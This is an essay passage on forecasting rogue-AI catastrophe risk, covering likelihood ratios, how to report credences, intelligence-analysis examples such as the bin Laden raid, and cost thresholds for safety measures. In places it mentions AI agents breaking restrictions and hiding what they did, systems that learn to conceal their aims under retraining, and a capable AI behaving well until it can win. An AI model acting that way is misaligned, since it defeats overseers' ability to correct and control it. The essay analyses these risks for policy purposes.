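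The second view could make sense if he thinks the really dangerous systems will be too careful to get caught, while clumsy ones will frighten governments into acting in time, as some members of the Institute's panel expected. People responded to the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI agents in both ways.

People disagree partly about which event to put into the likelihood ratio. Both sides would have thought it almost certain that an AI agent would break a rule sooner or later, so the ratio for that event is close to 1. A more detailed description, including how long the agent ran and whether it hid what it was doing, may favour one side. After an incident, people can also easily feel that they had always expected it, and both sides can then adjust their accounts until the ratio suits them.

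Writing the two probabilities down beforehand makes this harder. It also commits each forecaster to a response if nothing happens.

| | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the incident if a catastrophe is coming | 40% | 20% |
| Chance of the incident if not | 20% | 40% |
| Credence in a catastrophe now | 5% | 5% |
| Credence if the incident happens | 9.5% | 2.6% |
| Credence if it doesn't | 3.8% | 6.6% |
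| Overall chance of the incident | 21% | 39% |

The second forecaster may not like the last figure in his "doesn't" row, because if an incident would reassure him, two years without one should worry him. If he can't accept that, he doesn't believe in a ratio of one half. Likewise, the first forecaster can't treat every incident as alarming and every quiet period as meaningless. The questions that the two sides chose in advance in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project are a good example to follow. The two forecasters should also agree on the wording of their questions and on who will judge the answers, or they may end up arguing about a case like the US restriction on models that were already public.

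The bottom row is an ordinary forecast that can be scored at the end of 2028. If the incident happens, the first forecaster will receive a logarithmic penalty of 1.6 and the second 0.9, even though she is the one whose fears it increased. One such result would prove little, but the two could make twenty forecasts of this kind. Their scores would show who better understands how AI systems and the companies that run them behave. The scores wouldn't show which ratio was right, because that depends on whether such incidents tend to come before catastrophes, and there has been no catastrophe to compare them with.

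## Reporting the estimate and acting on it

Nobody can score the forecaster's estimate for 2050 yet, but ministers, companies and newspaper readers may want to use it now. Narayanan and Kapoor criticize such estimates in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, but they also ask forecasters to explain clearly what process they used and what evidence they considered. She can explain both in six lines.

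| Part of the report | The forecaster's entry |
|---|---|
| Event and deadline | AI systems that act against their operators' wishes, and that nobody can stop, kill more than a tenth of humanity by the end of 2050, allowing for the precautions people will probably take |
| Independent impression | 4% |
| All-things-considered credence | 7% |
| Main evidence | Agents have broken restrictions they understood, and almost any goal gives a system a reason to seek power. But companies can still observe and retrain their systems. There are no relevant past cases |
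| Range of reasonable credences | 0.05% to 34%, mostly because people disagree about whether a system would escape control |
| What would change the number | Good evidence that retraining only teaches systems to hide their aims would double both figures. Good evidence that retraining works would halve them, and seems twice as likely to turn up |

The last line comes from her 20% chance that a system escapes control, which she would raise to 40% or lower to 10%. If she has room for only one figure, she should give the 7% and state the event and deadline in the same sentence.

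Hubinger's post, as quoted in Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, gave an event, a deadline and a probability of more than 10%, but didn't explain how he reached that figure. "More than 10%" sets no upper limit, so it fits both 11% and 90%, even though moving someone from 11% to 90% would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 73. Readers also couldn't tell whether he had allowed for sceptics' views, or what finding would bring his estimate below 10%.

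Axios compared such warnings to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The forecaster's six lines would give an alarmed reader something to check. They wouldn't remove the alarm, and they shouldn't, since nobody would accept a 4% chance of catastrophe on an aircraft either.

### The search for bin Laden

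Leaving out the numbers can be worse. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success". Friedman (2019) recounts in *War and Chance* that the officer who wrote the report meant this as a warning, and later said that the Chiefs had put the odds at about three in ten. The head of the Marine Corps took the phrase to mean that the plan should work, and President Kennedy came to believe that the Chiefs had endorsed the plan.

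Fifty years later, Obama received plenty of numbers and had trouble using them. Besides the 95% from the head of the bin Laden team and Morell's 60%, many officials put the chance that bin Laden was in the compound at about 80%. A "red team" assigned to argue against the evidence said 40% or even 30%. Obama complained that this gave him "not more certainty but more confusion", and settled on about fifty-fifty.

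Friedman and Zeckhauser (2013), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, calculate that the estimates of the chance that Osama bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound (40%, 60%, 80% and 95%) average 69%. They would have given less weight to the red team's 40%, because the team had instructions to be sceptical. Without that figure, the average is 78%. They suspect that Obama gave the low figures too much influence, and note that people often fall back on 50% when a question is complicated.

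The officials expressed their doubts only through the spread of their figures. Obama couldn't tell from that spread whether another month of surveillance might settle the question, which would be a reason to wait, or whether the officials read the same evidence differently, in which case waiting wouldn't help. James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, later called the figures "percentages of confidence" and said he didn't find them particularly meaningful. The phrase mixes up how likely something is with how much evidence there is for it.

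People also sometimes adjust a probability to be on the safe side. Friedman and Zeckhauser object that the safe side depends on the decision. An analyst who fears a failed raid will lower her estimate of the chance that bin Laden is there, while one who fears a terrorist attack will raise her estimate of the chance of an attack. With rogue AI, people who fear a catastrophe may round up and people who fear needless regulation may round down, and a reader who doesn't know which way an estimate was rounded can't correct for it. *Perils of Prudence* likewise separates measuring a risk from deciding what to do about it. The forecaster should report the 7% she believes and let the minister decide how cautious to be.

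### Why one figure is enough for an immediate choice

Suppose you draw a marble from one of two urns and win a prize if it's red. One urn has 40% red marbles and the other has 80%, and you can't tell them apart. Your chance of winning is 60%. If you acted as though it were lower, you would be treating the 40% urn as more likely, although you have no reason to. If you thought the 80% urn was twice as likely, your chance would be 67%.

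Friedman and Zeckhauser conclude that someone who has to act now should treat "between 40% and 80%" exactly like "60%", unless they have a reason to favour part of the range. An analyst who gives only a range therefore implies a single figure, which may not be the one she intended. For example, if "remote" means anything from 0 to 10%, a reader with no other information should take it as 5%, which could vastly overstate the chance of a North Korean nuclear attack this year.

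Many people would still rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black marbles than on one with an unknown mix, often regardless of whether they win on red or on black. To justify both choices by the odds, they would have to think that red and black each have less than a 50% chance in the unknown urn, which is impossible because the two chances must add up to 100%. Defenders of imprecise credences would deny that every range of probabilities implies a single figure, but a president still has to decide whether to order the raid.

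The forecaster should never publish her range of 0.05% to 34% without her credence of 7%, because a minister might take the midpoint of the range as her estimate. The midpoint is about 17%, more than twice her credence.

A range can still matter to someone who can wait before acting. Estimates of "between 0 and 100%" and "50%" justify the same bet today, but the first may be much less resilient, meaning that new evidence is likely to change it more.

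### How officials respond to numbers

Some intelligence officials avoid stating probabilities as numbers because they fear that guesses will look scientific and encourage rash decisions. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this concern on 407 national security officials and 3,017 people recruited online.

In one experiment, participants read invented cases, such as a plan to rescue three American aid workers from a compound in Syria. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be there and that special forces would "very likely" get them out if they were. Others read 65% and 80% instead of those words. Both versions stressed that the analysts' judgments were subjective and based on incomplete information. Participants then rated their support for acting and their support for waiting for more information, each on a seven-point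 scale.

Numbers made people more cautious than words did. Among 199 officials who read only the hostage case, numbers lowered average support for the raid from 5.33 to 4.52 and raised support for waiting from 3.14 to 4.11. Among the online participants, they lowered support for acting by 0.45 points. But among the 208 officials who read three different cases, support for acting fell by only 0.10 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.49).

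The researchers don't know whether the numbers made people think harder about the risks or whether people just disliked basing decisions on figures. Readers may also have multiplied 65% by 80% and got only a 52% chance of bringing the hostages home, which sounds worse than "likely" followed by "very likely".

People had more trouble producing numbers than reading them. In a second experiment, officials answered questions such as whether Russia's economy grew in 2014, using either percentages or seven set phrases. Those who used percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who used phrases, largely because they gave more extreme answers. The gap fell to 6% when the researchers converted the phrases to the probabilities people usually take them to mean, and the better-performing half of the officials showed no significant difference. Friedman and colleagues think training could correct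 the problem.

For rogue AI, greater caution could favor either restricting AI or doing nothing, because a minister might see either one as the gamble. In the hostage case, acting was the obvious gamble, so the experiment can't show which option numerical estimates would discourage for AI. The experiment also used figures like 65% and 80%, which are much easier to picture than 0.05%.

### When the range changes the decision

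Suppose a safety measure would cut the risk by a tenth and cost 0.1% of what the catastrophe would destroy. If the probability of a catastrophe is p, the measure saves on average 0.1 × p of the loss, so it is worth taking when

0.1 × p > 0.001, or p > 1%

The measure saves four times its cost at 4%, 34 times its cost at 34%, and only a twentieth of its cost at 0.05%. The table compares it with a much cheaper measure and a much more expensive one that also cut the risk by a tenth.

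| Cost, as a share of the loss | Worth taking above | At 0.05% | At 4% | At 7% | At 34% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004% | 0.04% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.1% | 1% | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1% | 10% | No | No | No | Yes |

Everyone whose estimate falls within the range can support the cheapest measure without agreeing on a probability, so it makes sense to look for such measures before arguing about p(doom). But people who estimate 0.05% would reject the measure that requires a probability of at least 0.1%, while those who estimate 4% would support it. A government that goes ahead with that measure owes the people it restricts a reason they can examine.

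The calculation also assumes that the measure works. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. Suppose a minister gives a 60% chance that the 0.1% measure cuts the risk by a tenth and a 40% chance that it raises the risk by a tenth. On average, the measure cuts the risk by only a fiftieth, so it is worth taking only if the risk is above 5%. That rules it out at the forecaster's estimate of 4%, but not at her estimate of 7%.

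A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that if we were certain to deflect any large asteroid, the chance of one hitting us would be about zero, but that would be no reason to stop deflecting them. The forecaster's 4% also depends on precautions she expects people to take, so a minister can't use it to argue that precautions are unnecessary. To judge one measure, the minister needs only a forecast with it and a forecast without it, such as 3.6% and 4%. This doesn't require imagining AI without precautions, which the reader said we can't sensibly do because companies make their products controllable in order to sell them. The reader therefore went too far in concluding that the probabilities are useless for policy.

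### Finding out more before acting

Friedman and Zeckhauser describe three situations in which analysts might have told Obama there was a 70% chance that bin Laden was in the compound. The situations differ in what analysts could learn in another month. To put a value on waiting, suppose that a raid gains 45 points if he is there and loses 55 points if he isn't, so it is worth launching if the chance that he is there is above 55%.

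| What another month could bring | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|
| The estimate ends at 60%, 70% or 80%, all equally likely | 0 points |
| 5% chance of learning that he isn't there, 20% chance of falling to 50%, 75% chance of rising to 80% | 3.75 points |
| 15% chance of learning that he isn't there, 35% chance of learning that he is, 50% chance of no change | 8.25 points |

Waiting helps only if it might lead Obama to call off a raid he would otherwise order. In the top row it never would, because even 60% is enough to go ahead. In the bottom row, waiting has a 15% chance of preventing a 55-point mistake, an expected gain of 8.25 points. But bin Laden might also notice the surveillance and leave. If that risk meant an expected loss of 5 points from a month's delay, waiting would be worthwhile only in the bottom row.

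The same reasoning applies to tests of whether retraining works, which would move the forecaster's 7% estimate to either 14% or 3.5%. The 0.1% measure is worth taking at either figure, so a government that waits for the results gains nothing and leaves the risk higher in the meantime.

The 1% measure is different, because it is worth taking at 14% but not at 7%. At 14% it saves 1.4% of the loss and costs 1%, for a net gain of 0.4%. The forecaster thinks that result has a one-in-three chance, so the tests are worth up to about 0.13% of the loss. But companies may release many more systems while the tests are running. If the delay halved the measure's effect, it would save only 0.7% of the loss even at 14%, and the tests would no longer help with this decision.

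### Pascal's wager

These calculations give strange results when the loss is enormous. The mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God even if His existence is very unlikely, because the reward for believing would be infinite. Narayanan and Kapoor see similar reasoning in some arguments about AI. Some people consider human extinction almost unimaginably bad because it would prevent every life that might follow. The larger the loss, the lower the probability needed to justify a precaution, until a one-in-a-trillion risk justifies almost any precaution. But the same reasoning would rule out that precaution if it had a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing extinction itself, so it is little help in deciding what to do.

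The usual reply is that people who worry about AI don't rely on such tiny probabilities. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that AI safety workers, when asked about the chance of human extinction in the next decade, gave answers like 10%, 20% or 50%, and never one in a sextillion. Freitas-Groff (2023) looked at past cases and got starting estimates of 5% to 60% for AGI taking control of the resources humans now control, though most comparisons didn't support better-than-even odds of doom. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* adds that people routinely prevent or insure against one-in-a-million risks. Even the bottom of the forecaster's range is 500 times that.

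She doesn't need to count future generations either. Her event would kill at least 800 million people, so a 4% chance of it means at least 32 million expected deaths, and a 0.05% chance means at least 400,000.

The reply that 1% is an ordinary probability answers the comparison with Pascal, but it doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's other objection, which is about evidence. They accept that even a 1% risk to billions of lives would justify drastic policies, perhaps including a halt to AI development, and that is why they don't want governments to rely on a 1% estimate with so little evidence behind it.

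A high p(doom) also doesn't guarantee that a particular precaution is sensible. *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* imagines that God will toss a coin to decide whether everyone goes to heaven or hell, and that a stranger offers you a tiny chance of affecting the outcome. Hell has a 50% probability, but you still almost certainly won't make a difference. The 0.1% measure does well by this standard. It lowers the risk from 4% to 3.6%, a 1 in 250 chance of preventing the catastrophe, and even if the initial risk is only 0.05%, the chance is 1 in 20,000. One researcher's work might have a far smaller chance. A commenter on the post replies that if everybody refused to make tiny contributions, they would lose the large combined benefit.

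### Policies for low and high risk

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". Better computer security at AI companies might qualify, because it would also keep out ordinary thieves. A reader rightly asked them whether policies shouldn't also be helpful if the risk is high, because a subsidy for faster AI development might be helpful if the risk is negligible but disastrous if it is 34%.

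Their test would also exclude the 0.1% measure, since it wastes money if the risk is negligible. If 0.05% is the right estimate, a government that takes the measure wastes the equivalent of 0.095% of the loss. If 34% is right, a government that rejects it gives up a net saving of 3.3% of the loss, about 35 times as much. A government that considers only the low end of the range will overlook this larger possible mistake. The comparison doesn't prove that the government should take the measure, because 34% may be much less credible than 0.05%.

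Few policies are the best choice whether the risk is high or low, but a government can come closer by deciding in advance what evidence would make it take stronger measures. It could require companies to report whenever their agents break restrictions, and pass a law that suspends the training of more powerful systems if tests show that retraining only teaches AI systems to hide their aims. If the risk is really 0.05%, the main expense will probably have been paperwork. Narayanan and Kapoor also want policymaking to respond better to new evidence. But such a law helps only if the evidence arrives before the catastrophe, and people who expect a capable AI to behave well until it can win doubt that the evidence will come in time.
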